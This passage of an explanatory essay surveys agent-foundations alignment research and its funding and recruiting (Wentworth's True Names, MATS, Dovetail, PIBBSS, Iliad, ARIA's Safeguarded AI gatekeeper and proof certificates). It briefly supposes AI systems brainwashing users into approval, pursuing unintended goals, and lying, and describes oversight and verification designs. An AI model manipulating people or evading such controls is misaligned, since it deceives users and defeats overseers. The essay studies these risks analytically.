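The eavesdropper's chance of guessing X correctly rises from one in three to two in three. This device would pass a rule requiring zero correlation but fail one requiring zero mutual information. Mutual information is zero only if X and Y are independent, in which case no value of Y changes the odds on X, so even a cleverer adversary could learn nothing about X from Y.

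Wentworth calls a definition like this a "True Name", meaning a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under heavy optimisation. He wants True Names for concepts including optimisation, goals, world models and abstraction. To test a candidate, researchers would have to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

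The essay uses Shannon's measure without mentioning him. In the discussion of *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth writes that finding True Names is a rare skill and that "there aren't a lot of Claude Shannons or Judea Pearls".

### Does the radio example work?

A commenter called TLW objected that no engineer can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin three times and both get heads, heads, tails. Estimated from these tosses alone, the mutual information is 0.918 bits, the same as for the leaky device, even though the coins are independent. TLW compared Wentworth's argument to solving the halting problem by assuming a machine that solves it. Turing proved that a closely related machine can't exist, so his work counts against the pitch here.

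Wentworth answered that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, and that approximation alone does little harm. If a proxy is always within ε of an option's true value, then at worst it underrates the best option by ε and overrates the one it picks by ε, so the pick is at most 2ε worse than the best. Counting nails failed because the count was wildly wrong about a kind of nail the planners hadn't considered.

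The arithmetic is correct, but it requires the proxy to be close *everywhere*, including in situations nobody has tested. Only an understanding of how the system works can establish that. Engineers have that understanding of radio waves and lead shielding, but nobody yet has it for the goals of a large neural network. Wentworth wants the theory to provide it.

Another commenter pointed out that two variables can each carry no information about a secret and still reveal it together. For example, a secret key might be a single random bit and the device's electricity use another, with a radio signal that is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. Neither the radio signal nor the electricity use reveals anything about the key on its own, but anyone who has both can work it out. The definition still works, because the designer can require zero mutual information between the key and everything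 an adversary observes, taken together, but the designer has to include the electricity use in those observations.

One of Wentworth's defenders reached much the same conclusion, arguing that the right definition protects against clever use of a channel the designer knows about. It won't reveal a channel the designer has missed, though it can guide the search for one, since a proof makes its assumptions explicit. The defender conceded that this isn't enough if True Names are supposed to make a plan safe against unlimited optimisation. Wentworth called the account "basically right".

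The one-time pad, another of Wentworth's examples, illustrates this. It scrambles a message with a random key of the same length. Cryptographers trusted it long before Shannon published a proof in 1949 that the scrambled text has zero mutual information with the message. The proof assumes that nobody uses a key twice. Soviet agencies reused some keys in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read some of their messages.

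### Could "human values" have a True Name?

Wentworth does not assume that human values have a True Name, and writes of it "insofar as such a thing exists". He suggests that researchers might instead define a pointer to those values, meaning a process that produces the right answer without anyone having to write it down. For example, nobody has a formula for the value of a nail, but competition and manufacturers' reputations reliably lead to useful nails.

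A commenter named Charlie doubted that even the pointer would be tidy. He counts some of his intuitions as real values and others as mere biases, and the line he draws between them is very messy. Wentworth replied that anything looks messy until someone finds the right concepts. As an undergraduate, he had told his adviser that some of their goals in systems biology were unrealistic because living things are inherently messy, and he later decided he had been completely wrong. Charlie answered that even if people can understand biology, it is still far more complicated than the abstractions of physics.

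Another commenter, Steve, raised probably the most difficult objection. He expected researchers to eventually describe how people come to have preferences, but he thought they would still have to decide what an AI system should do about them. His own preferences contradict one another and might involve things that don't exist, such as ghosts. A system that followed whatever he would approve of in hindsight could brainwash him into approving. Measurement won't answer Steve's question, and Shannon's work didn't require him to answer a similar one about which messages people ought to send.

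Mathematicians have already shown that majority preferences do not always give a group a consistent ranking of its options. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and another C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A commenter who cited results of this kind still expected useful definitions of a group's values to exist, but thought finding them would mean giving up the ordinary idea of collective values.

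"Goal" is a better candidate for a formal definition. With a sound one, researchers could inspect a trained system for goals its developers never intended, without settling what people should want. But Shannon's formula measures the information in a message regardless of what the message is about, while a goal is always about something. A large part of the problem is determining whether a system's "diamond" refers to actual diamond. Mutual information shows that a definition can withstand pressure, but it is weak evidence that "goal" has such a definition.

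Wentworth said that it would count against his claim if many clever people with strong incentives failed to find a clean definition. He added that such evidence is usually weak because so few people have the necessary skill. He may be right, but this makes his claim hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the people who failed lacked Shannon's skill.

### Natural abstractions and the people who paid for them

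Wentworth also uses mutual information in his research. In *The Telephone Theorem* he considers the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each step can only preserve or reduce the mutual information with the original message, which can't fall below zero. Over a long enough line, the only information that survives is what the players pass on almost perfectly. For example, if the message is a single bit and each player flips it 1% of the time, about 0.92 bits of information remain after one whisper. After a hundred, about 0.013 bits remain, and the last player guesses the original bit correctly 57% of the time.

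Wentworth thinks something similar happens in the physical world, where most details about an object are lost at a distance and a few facts survive. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds will therefore arrive at many of the same concepts. If so, an AI system might already have a concept close to what people mean by "good", and researchers would have some chance of finding it. *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the alignment podcast AXRP, covers agency in bacteria and financial markets, which are existing systems he can study.

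The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on the long-run future, gave Wentworth $30,000 in 2019 to develop a theory of abstraction. He had just attended MIRI's summer fellows programme, and the fund cited strong testimonials and the attention his posts received from senior researchers. The fund's *May 2021* grant report records another $35,000 grant to him to develop tools for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis. Four of the six fund managers gave this grant the highest possible score.

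Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI had recruited during its 2018 drive, wrote the 2021 rationale as a guest manager. He found Wentworth's work very exciting but would have supported him regardless, because he thought researchers with a good record should have "a sort of tenure" to follow their own ideas. He also reported that Garrabrant and Demski were very positive. These are reasonable grounds for a small grant, but Hubinger, Garrabrant and Demski had all worked at MIRI, so this was a far less independent test than the one Open Philanthropy had given MIRI in 2016.

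Adam Shimi received $60,000 in the same round. He had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing and wanted to move into alignment, where he planned to formalise what it means for a system to be goal-directed. Adam Gleave, the manager who explained the grant, doubted that anyone would find a definition that everyone accepted, but he supported the attempt because it could expose hidden assumptions and reduce confusion. Neither rationale compared the work to Shannon's.

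### Training theorists at MATS

Wentworth tried to train other researchers through MATS, originally the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers with mentors. In *MATS Models*, he writes that each team in his summer 2022 group had a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator", who helped the theorist put ideas into words and then wrote them up. In one exercise, the theorist tried to turn an intuition into a mathematical conjecture while a partner kept demanding concrete examples. Wentworth reported that nearly everybody was too polite to demand enough examples.

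Participants in this training read Shannon's 1948 article, Turing's paper on how patterns form in living things, or one of Einstein's 1905 papers, and took notes on the prose rather than the content. Wentworth's example of how discovery works was the transistor, which came out of repeated exchanges between theory and experiment. He argued that there are so many possible theories that researchers need a lot of information to narrow them down. That information can come from experiments or from what people already know about the world, and theory helps researchers decide what to look at. This account is quite different from the idea that a theorist can find the answer decades before engineers do, and it is a sounder basis for training people.

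He found experimentalists the easiest to recruit, since machine learning experience shows up on a CV. Theoretical ability was the hardest to recognise, especially because promising theorists often explain themselves badly. He admitted he had no idea whether his exercises had a lasting effect, although participants said they were valuable.

One member of the 2022 group, Thomas Larsen, had been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Kosoy and Appel developed. In a testimonial published by MATS, he says he chose it because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. He thought the programme made him learn more than three times as fast. He returned for Soares's group in the winter and now works at the AI Futures Project. MATS chooses which testimonials to publish, so this one is weak evidence about the typical participant, but it shows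 that an elegant theory can attract someone before they have an opinion about its importance.

Other mentors also offered theory. The announcement *SERI MATS Program* named 17 mentors for winter 2022, including Wentworth, Soares and Kosoy, and people who ran experiments on neural networks. The AI Alignment Forum files under the programme posts such as an illustrated guide to Garrabrant's mathematics and an article on bargaining between infra-Bayesian agents. MATS's *Summer 2026* page still lists agent foundations among its topics, after interpretability, control, evaluations, governance and cybersecurity.

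### Dovetail

Alex Altair, a former MATS participant, set up a smaller programme. In *Work with me on agent foundations*, he advertised a paid role that could be anything from an internship to a postdoctoral position, or even a post as his adviser. The group later took the name Dovetail. Altair describes its first few months in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025).

Altair received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three. A fourth fellow, who had worked with him before, joined automatically. One of the fellows was a Harvard undergraduate. Altair rejected some applicants because their mathematics was too weak, and others because it was too strong for him to help. The Long-Term Future Fund had given him $60,000. By mid-February he had spent about $24,000 of it on fellows' pay, at $25 an hour for roughly 1,000 hours.

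In three months, the group wrote four explanations of existing ideas, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces, but no papers. Altair said this was essentially because they had no results worth a paper yet. New people needed about three months just to learn the background, so he extended the fellowship by four months. He also said, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result." He had taught himself much of his mathematics and couldn't keep up with four separate technical projects. For a recruit judging how a group like this will do, Altair's report is far more useful than Shannon's and Turing's successes.

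In a separate essay, *Agent foundations*, Altair compares the field to the founding of computer science. He points out that once people had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to build, they could study computation without worrying about what the machine was made of. He thinks the same may be possible for agents, and that decades of ordinary life and many conversations with other researchers have given him enough observations to work from. Turing also began with something familiar, a person calculating on paper. But several very different definitions of computation turned out to be equivalent, which is a strong reason to trust them, and definitions of agency haven't converged like that. A lifetime among people may also be a poor guide to trained neural networks.

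The group's next call, *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship*, makes no such comparison. By then Dovetail had funding from ARIA, a British government research agency, and offered fellows ten weeks' pay at a rate of £36,000 a year, with a possible extension to a full year. Altair and his colleague Alfred Harwood wanted four to six people, from keen undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, who were ready for graduate-level mathematics. They were now willing to talk to applicants who knew far more mathematics than they did. They warned that results usually take longer than ten weeks and asked for some kind of write-up instead.

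One of the problems the call offers is to extend a theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, which is probably the closest thing to an existing information theory of agents. The theorem limits how much a controller can gain by observing what it controls. For example, suppose a lamp is on or off at random, and a controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone. If the controller can't observe the lamp, it can't make the outcome any more predictable. If it has a sensor that is wrong 11% of the time, and flips the switch whenever the sensor reads "on", the lamp ends up off 89% of the time, and the uncertainty about it falls from 1 bit to about 0.5. The sensor's reading carries about 0.5 bits of mutual information with the lamp's original state, and by the theorem the controller can't gain more than this.

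This is a limit of the kind Shannon found, applied to acting instead of communicating. Entropy measures only how predictable the result is, so a controller that left the lamp *on* 89% of the time would score equally well even if everyone wanted it off. Dovetail therefore proposed a version that measures the change in utility, or one that covers several steps in a row.

Another suggested project starts from a recent proof that any agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its environment. Dovetail wanted to prove the same conclusion for a more plausible set of goals, and a fellow who joined in November 2025 has been working on extending results of this kind. Dovetail's listing *Research Fellowship (2026)* advertises another ten-week fellowship, this time only for people based in Britain.

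### Kosoy's call for mathematicians

Vanessa Kosoy, whose draft divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016, makes a much more urgent appeal. In her learning-theoretic agenda, she seeks to build a theory of aligned agents on computational learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and computation a learner needs to do well.

A simple result illustrates that subject. Suppose a learner has 1,024 rules for predicting yes or no, one of which is always right. It predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict, and discards every rule that turns out wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner can make at most ten mistakes, whatever questions it gets. Anyone can check this guarantee about the learner's behaviour. The guarantee depends on the right rule being on the list, and infra-Bayesianism tries to provide guarantees when it isn't.

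Kosoy's call for fellows for summer 2026, when PIBBSS was to host them, argues that a catastrophe caused by unaligned superintelligence is the most pressing problem of our time, and that her agenda is the best remaining hope of solving the technical part of it. Even if governments slow AI down, she says, that would only give people more time, and somebody would have to use it. She tells mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists who can contribute that this is probably the most important thing they could do. The call doesn't invoke a founding theory, mention Shannon or Turing, or promise that anyone will found a science.

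Her argument partly answers the objection that founding theories take decades to become useful. If governance gains enough time, a slow theory may still be ready before it is needed. But she doesn't estimate how much time her agenda requires or how likely it is to succeed, and the call gives no reasons for her confidence in it. MIRI had also grown pessimistic about technical work by 2024, but it responded by putting policy ahead of research.

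Kosoy points applicants to a reading list and video lectures, so mathematicians can examine what she is offering. She says that many of the problems are ready for people to work on in parallel. She asks more of applicants than Dovetail does, requiring them to have already proved original, non-trivial theorems. She expects most of them to be doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, although she requires no formal credentials. Fellows choose a project from her list, usually to explain an existing idea more rigorously and perhaps prove some basic results about it. Exceptional fellows might then receive a paid research fellowship at CORAL, her organisation, if it has the money.

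## PIBBSS and the Iliad programmes

PIBBSS, which was to host Kosoy's fellows, recruits mainly by asking researchers to apply what they already know about brains, evolution or institutions. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded it in 2021. The initials stand for Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, and it now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt. In its 2024 call for fellows, PIBBSS described its "epistemic bet" that people can understand key aspects of alignment through parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. By then, its mentors had included Wentworth, Demski and David Dalrymple.

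### A pitch built on borrowing

PIBBSS's *Introducing the Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems*, which presented the first fellowship, begins by discussing aliens. Nobody can observe them, but the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argued that natural selection limits how they could behave, so animals on Earth are evidence about them. Alignment researchers were also unable to observe the AI systems they worried about.

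Few of these researchers had time to learn a second subject properly, and experts in other subjects had little reason to learn about alignment. PIBBSS therefore had alignment researchers propose projects and paid experts to work on them for 12 weeks. One sample project came from evolutionary biology. Organisms may withstand mutations either because robust designs are so common that a random search tends to find them, or because selection favours robustness. If the first explanation also held for AI training, developers might get robust behaviour without aiming for it, but if the second held, they would have to train for it.

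PIBBSS does not invoke Shannon or Turing in recruiting fellows. Its 2022 call lists ten fields, including ecology, legal theory and media studies, but not mathematics. PIBBSS (2023) named evolutionary biology, neuroscience, linguistics and sociology. The latest call, for a fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026, lists mathematics first but still does not promise that anyone will found a science. PIBBSS fellows and researchers have encountered information theory as a tool. The first fellows heard an introductory lecture on it, and two later researchers used it to study lying in language models.

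A recruiter who cites Turing asks a mathematician to leave an established subject for one without foundations. PIBBSS tells a neuroscientist that what she already knows is useful and that she can return to her career after three months. The PIBBSS offer is much easier to accept, but it depends on theory from her field fitting AI alignment. Shannon's 1956 warning against extending a finished theory to other subjects applies directly here.

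PIBBSS named shallow analogies as the first way the fellowship could fail. It relied on the expert to notice mistakes about their own field, such as biology, and on the alignment researcher to notice mistakes about AI. This is a sensible check, although the alignment researcher had proposed the project and so wasn't a neutral judge.

### Where the borrowing was hard

The first fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows. In its review, PIBBSS judged that six to ten of them had made interesting progress. About half of the projects on agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds went well. Specialists in decision theory or cognitive science already knew much of the vocabulary of these topics, so they could start quickly. But the organisers conceded that such work would help alignment mostly indirectly.

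Projects that tried to explain machine learning systems were closer to practical alignment but more difficult. An evolutionary biologist trying to explain deep learning first had to work out what in a neural network corresponded to a gene or an organism. Mentors were less excited by the results, and the projects that succeeded tended to have fellows who already knew machine learning.

This counts somewhat against the bet. Borrowing was easiest where its benefit was least direct, and prior knowledge of AI helped where the benefit would have been most direct. The evidence is thin because only about five projects were in the difficult group. But a fellow the next year similarly reported that methods from computational neuroscience don't carry over one to one, and that some may be useless in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

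### Two theories that did carry over

PIBBSS cites computational mechanics and singular learning theory when it argues that bringing in established academics is worthwhile. James Crutchfield pioneered computational mechanics, which describes what an observer must keep track of to predict a process as well as possible. For example, a machine might print 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random, and repeat this cycle forever. Someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know where in the cycle it is. If the first digit they see is 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the probability is 2/3 that a random digit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If they then see another 1, it must be the random digit, and they know that 0 and 1 will follow.

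The best predictor has to track three probabilities, one for each place in the cycle. They add up to 1, so one can draw them as a point in a triangle. The theory predicts what a network should represent before anyone looks inside it. Adam Shai and colleagues reported in 2024 that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, represent such points in their internal activity when trained on sequences like this. This is a real success for an imported theory, but the experimenters knew the hidden process because they had designed it. Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind human writing.

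Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory explains why a learner might prefer some solutions to others that fit the data equally well. For example, suppose two models each have one adjustable number *w* and are exactly right when *w* = 0, but the error grows as *w*² in the first and as *w*⁴ in the second. If an error of 0.0001 is acceptable, *w* can be up to 0.01 away from zero in the first model and up to 0.1 away in the second, so ten times as many settings are good enough. The theory measures this with the local learning coefficient, λ, which is 1/2 for the first model and 1/4 for the second. Lower values mean that more settings give nearly the same behaviour.

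Watanabe's formula for the "free energy" of a region of settings is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where *n* is the number of data points and L is the average error of the region's best setting. A Bayesian learner, which weighs every setting by how well it explains the data, prefers regions with low F and gives each a weight proportional to e^−F. With 10,000 data points and an equal fit, it therefore favours the second model by about 10,000^(1/4), or ten to one. As data accumulate, nL grows much faster than λ log n, so the learner can switch rather suddenly from a simple solution to a more complicated and accurate one. Researchers in developmental interpretability look for changes of this kind during training, in the hope of seeing when a network acquires a new ability.

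Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which corrects one setting step by step, rather than by weighing every possible setting. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2023 fellowship describes how one fellow, Guillaume Corlouer, tested this difference on very small models. The theory's predictions held when training moved into one of the highly degenerate regions, but seemed to conflict with what happened when training got stuck in one. The imported mathematics is sound, but it is still unclear how closely it describes the systems people build.

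### The case PIBBSS made to donors

PIBBSS used both theories in an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. It asked for $3 million to cover 18 months, with a minimal version at $1.2 million and a larger one at $5.1 million. About $30,000 would pay for one more fellow for three months. PIBBSS said it sought more accomplished people than other programmes did, from mid-doctorate students to professors, and paired senior theorists with engineers who could run experiments for them.

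As evidence that finding such people works, PIBBSS cited Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an adviser and board member who had "scouted" the mathematician Daniel Murfet for AI safety. It credited the scouting with originating developmental interpretability, the main subject of the research organisation Timaeus, where Gietelink Oldenziel also worked. Its other example was Shai, a neuroscientist with a Caltech doctorate who became a PIBBSS affiliate and founded Simplex to develop computational mechanics for AI safety.

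PIBBSS can fairly claim some credit for Simplex, since it supported Shai's research and improved his experiments. Murfet's case is evidence that one adviser chose well. To judge scouting as a method, a donor would also need to know how many other academics the scouts approached and what came of them. Nobody can count the mathematicians of the 1930s who seemed as promising as Turing but failed, but PIBBSS could in principle publish its own figures.

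The appeal does make historical comparisons, but to engineering and medicine. Early bridges often collapsed, and it took a couple of hundred years before engineers could quantify the risk. Safe vaccines needed immunology, microbiology and epidemiology. These examples show why a mature science is worth having, but in both cases people used the technology before the science matured. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, long before anyone had shown that germs cause disease. PIBBSS added that AI needs a mature science faster than bridge building did. It gave significant weight to superintelligence arriving within about 3 to 15 years and wanted a theory good enough for such a system to work on the first critical try. Bridge builders could learn from collapses, so their history is little help in judging whether that is possible.

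Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave $25,000, the minimum the project needed to go ahead. He thought PIBBSS mainly supported "blue sky" or basic research, some of which was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment turned out to be very hard. He considered MATS's mix of projects the better overall strategy, but since AI companies and MATS already covered the more practical work, he thought it made sense for someone to fund the rest. He also valued PIBBSS as a place for people who connect theory with experiment and sometimes start new lines of research. He thought training them takes one or two years, which a ten-week programme like MATS can't offer.

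But Kidd also wrote that he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts. Austin Chen, who approved the project for Manifund, said he was generally deferring to Kidd. Another supporter, Gavin Leech, wrote that he quite often found that impressive newcomers to AI safety had come through PIBBSS, and disclosed that he had volunteered on its admissions team. Donors can learn from their support that well-connected people respected PIBBSS, but none of the three claimed to have assessed the theories.

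### Who came and what they produced

| Fellowship | Fellows | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | Philosophy (about 5), physics and complex systems (4), neuroscience and cognitive science (4), biology (3), economics (2), chemistry (1), computational social science (1) |
| 2023 | 18 | Typically late doctoral students and postdocs, with about three years' more research experience than in 2022 |
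| 2024 | 12 | More senior again, with an assistant professor of mathematics and a journalist among them |

PIBBSS did reach professors, as claimed, although they were a minority. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, was a fellow in 2023. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a geometer at the University of Toronto, came the following year and worked out further terms in Watanabe's formula. Fernando Rosas, a lecturer at Sussex with more than 125 papers, became an affiliate. According to a testimonial in the Manifund appeal, he had seen only engineers building bigger models and vague talk about policy until he attended a PIBBSS retreat, where he met people who wanted a rigorous understanding of deep learning. PIBBSS chose which testimonials to print, but this one shows that rigour attracted at least one senior theorist without any comparison to Shannon.

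The number of people who stayed in alignment is much less clear. After the first fellowship, the organisers believed they had made a significant difference to 12 of the 20 fellows, and expected "some" to continue. They were positively surprised by how many of the 2023 group stayed committed, but gave no number. PIBBSS now counts more than 73 alumni who have moved into academia, government, AI safety labs or independent work. Since the first three fellowships had only 50 fellows, this is probably most of the participants so far. The figure isn't a retention rate, because "academia" could also include someone who returned to the same laboratory.

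The first group of PIBBSS fellows published little. The organisers thought academic habits were partly to blame, because fellows waited until they had a finished paper when a forum post would have let others criticise the idea sooner. From 2023 PIBBSS required three progress reports and a public talk, and the organisers were considerably happier with the output.

The results vary. Weil proposed making AI developers strictly liable for harm, with punitive damages to cover uninsurable risks, and the news site Vox reported on his work. Martín Soto looked for a decision-making algorithm with a set of desirable properties, found one that has many of them, and mapped which properties conflict. In 2024 Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied a common tool for splitting a network's activity into separate "features". He found that some features appear together far more often than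 they would if they were independent, which matters to anyone who interprets them one at a time.

Most judgements of this work come from people involved in it. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 fellowship reports that six of eight mentors rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher. The most striking praise came from Demski, who gave Soto a 20% chance of clearly surpassing everyone else in alignment, an estimate PIBBSS has quoted more than once. Reviewers for academic venues are more independent. One project from the 2022 fellowship and one from 2023 became papers at established conferences, on lifelong learning and on how agents learn social rules. Such reviewers can confirm that research is competent, but they don't assess whether it makes advanced AI safer. PIBBSS wrote fuller evaluations of the 2022 and 2024 fellowships, but it offered the first only to evaluators, on conditions, and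 the second to funders.

### Towards mathematics and physics

In his Manifund comment, Kidd worried that PIBBSS was giving up its stranger projects for mainstream interpretability, and he urged it to "embrace the weird". He was partly right. PIBBSS began choosing research directions itself in late 2023, and in January 2024 it started paying affiliates to pursue them for longer than a summer. Ammann stepped down as director that spring but stayed on as president of the board, and she now works on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. The 2024 fellows worked more on existing AI systems than earlier fellows had, and the organisers said afterwards that they wanted a better balance. PIBBSS's next work was mostly interpretability, but of a kind few other groups were doing.

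In 2025 PIBBSS invited proposals on renormalisation, a method physicists use to ignore detail systematically. For example, a long row of tiny magnets that each point up or down might have a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. If you ignore every second magnet, the rest behave like a row of the same kind with a correlation of 0.81. After four more rounds the correlation is only 0.03, so from far away the magnets look independent. A neural network may also discard detail as it turns an image or a sentence into concepts. PIBBSS wanted to understand how networks do this and to build a tool that lets people examine them at whatever level of detail makes sense to them.

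Distance defines what a larger scale means for a row of magnets, but nobody has settled what it means inside a neural network. According to the call, the idea of a human scale of interpretation was still fuzzy. The call invited experts in quantum field theory, statistical mechanics, condensed matter physics or information theory to apply, at $5,000 to $10,000 a month, in the hope that one of them would start an organisation as Shai had. PrincInt then advertised two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, for CAD $70,000 to $90,000 a year. Their topics include renormalisation, the geometry of learning, and methods for tracing a network's behaviour back to particular training examples.

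PIBBSS's partner in recruiting mathematicians was Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment that grew out of a conference series. The first conference came closest to being pitched as a search for a founding theory. In *Announcing ILIAD*, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) told applicants that the goal was "nothing less than finding the True Names of AI alignment". "True Names" is Wentworth's term for definitions that hold up under any amount of optimisation. He and Kosoy were among the speakers. By the third conference, in August 2026, Iliad no longer used the phrase and promised more modestly to build scientific foundations. It expected 150 to 200 people.

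In January and February 2026, PIBBSS and Iliad ran a six-week residency in London for mathematicians, theoretical physicists and theoretical computer scientists. In its call for applicants, PIBBSS offered $6,000 to $15,000 and listed 35 topics, from polyhedral geometry to voting. It described alignment as a field "just crystallizing its earliest general theoretical results" and said academics were extremely well placed to help. This again suggests that recruits could join a science at its start. But participants were asked only for a research proposal, which could win funding for another 6 to 24 months.

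The same call described the money available to academics moving into alignment as "vast". About a year earlier, Kidd had observed that large funders were moving away from agent foundations and interpretability, and PIBBSS had cancelled the closing retreat of its 2024 fellowship for lack of money. Funding may have improved by the time of the call, but someone about to leave a university post would be wise to check.

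Iliad then replaced the residency with a three-month fellowship and the Iliad Intensive, a month of full-time teaching. It accepted 16 of 40 applicants for the first Intensive, in April 2026. It mainly looked for mathematical expertise, but when a reader asked whether courses in calculus and probability, plus self-taught linear algebra and real analysis, were enough, the organisers answered that they probably would have been for April. They expected competition to increase.

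The participants recommended the course overall, though Iliad acknowledged that the teaching was uneven and that the choice of topics didn't convince everyone. Iliad also published the notes and exercises, so outsiders could check them for mistakes. MIRI's recruits of 2018 had no chance to make such checks before they joined. The course's introduction to agent foundations explains that an agent which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. It concludes that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it were maximising a single consistent measure of value. A commenter soon disputed this and pointed to an earlier post of his that the course hadn't cited. One counterexample is an agent that declines to rank some options, which can avoid these losses by never accepting anything worse than what it has already turned down.

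Iliad has expanded quickly since then. It selects applicants for its autumn programmes on "estimated mathematical strength". Gietelink Oldenziel has announced three more fellowship cohorts before the end of 2026, arguing that timelines are short and people should join the field as soon as possible. Short timelines are a good reason to hurry, but they also make it less likely that a mathematician who starts from the basics this autumn will finish a theory in time for anyone to use it.

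## ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, tried to get a usable theory sooner. It told theorists what their mathematics had to do and planned to pay engineers to turn the results into software. ARIA's programme directors choose the projects. David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as davidad, directed the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, and Ammann joined him as a technical specialist after PIBBSS.

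Dalrymple was especially interested in category theorists, who study how mathematical structures relate to one another and how to combine them. Before the programme began, *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (davidad and Lynch, 2023) challenged them to build tools for understanding systems on a global scale.

### Proof instead of testing

Dalrymple argued in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (November 2023) that tests can't certify powerful AI reliably enough. One of his examples was the board game Go. AlphaGo astonished professionals with its play against the former world champion Lee Sedol, but a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, later learned to beat programs considered even stronger. The programs failed to detect when he was about to capture a ring of their stones.

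If a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that it fails in less than about 0.3% of cases. But that figure applies only to cases drawn the same way as the tests, and Pelrine used a kind of position that rarely occurs in ordinary games.

The programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system act only within limits people have agreed on. The gatekeeper starts with a world model, a mathematical description of the other system's surroundings and how they can change. Experts must be able to read and check this model. They also write a specification that sets the largest acceptable probability of harm, such as an injury to someone who would have been safe if the other system had done nothing.

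An AI system then searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in that world model. It has to deliver the proof as a certificate that a small, simple program can check. Finding a certificate can be much harder than checking one. For example, it takes some work to discover that 8,051 isn't prime, but anyone can confirm it by multiplying 83 by 97. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a bad proof won't pass the check.

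Suppose a controller has to keep a power grid from overloading. Each minute the load moves one step, towards the limit with probability at most 1/3 and otherwise away from it, and it starts ten steps below the limit. To bound the chance that it ever gets there, give each state a score of 2^−d, where *d* is the number of steps left. One step closer doubles the score and one step further away halves it, so the average score after a move is at most

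(1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2) × 2^−d = 2^−d.

The score never rises on average. It starts at 1/1,024 and would be 1 at the limit, so the chance of ever overloading is at most 1/1,024. For a real grid, an AI system might take a long time to find a suitable score, but checking it would still be fairly simple. The calculation also covers every probability up to 1/3, so the modeller doesn't need to know the exact figure. Dalrymple wanted all the guarantees to be this cautious, holding for a whole family of plausible models.

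He also planned for cases where the proof fails. If the verifier can't confirm that the main controller's next action is safe, a simpler backup controller takes over. The backup may do the job less well, but its guarantees cover a wider range of situations.

### Aircraft and databases

Dalrymple doesn't invoke Shannon or Turing in the thesis. His main comparison is with safety engineering, since he wanted AI to meet the standards people expect of critical infrastructure. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives nuclear power and passenger aviation as examples. These illustrate the purpose of a guarantee but don't show that theorists can provide one for AI, and aircraft engineers learned a great deal from investigating crashes.

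In its call for theorists, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered the hope that, in the best case, the new way of representing uncertain knowledge could have an impact like that of Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model. This is the nearest thing to a founding-theory comparison. In many earlier databases, a programmer had to follow stored links from one record to the next. Codd put the data in tables and gave users a precise way to ask for what they wanted, such as every customer in Leeds who bought a kettle. The software then worked out how to find it. The query language SQL grew out of his model.

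Codd is a better comparison for ARIA's purpose than Shannon. He designed a general language for other people to implement, as ARIA wanted to do, and companies were selling SQL databases by 1979. But businesses already had working databases when he began, and they knew what a customer or an order was. ARIA's theorists had to find a language to describe epidemics, power grids and neural networks, including how these affect one another and what is unknown about them.

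Dalrymple needed results almost as quickly as Codd's work had produced them. He modelled a race in which two developers each choose between ordinary AI and AI with guarantees. Under his assumptions, both could rationally agree to choose the safer route if it took less than 15 years and produced more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. A theory that took as long as Shannon's to become practical would miss that 15-year limit by 30 years.

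### What ARIA asked of theorists

The theory part of the programme, Technical Area 1.1, opened for applications on 11 April 2024. ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year and expected to make 10 to 16 awards, averaging about £220,000 to £350,000 each. It planned another £1.9 million for a second year, which would bring theory's share to about 9% of the programme's budget. ARIA funded theory first because most of the programme's thesis depended on it.

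Applicants had to choose a problem that might be critical to the language, explain how they would recognise success, and say how the work differed from what they would have done without ARIA. They didn't need a plan for the whole language. Individuals could apply without a university, and ARIA was willing to pay for more than 80% of a senior academic's time. ARIA required open publication, so applicants, unlike MIRI's recruits of 2018, could expect outsiders to read and criticise their work.

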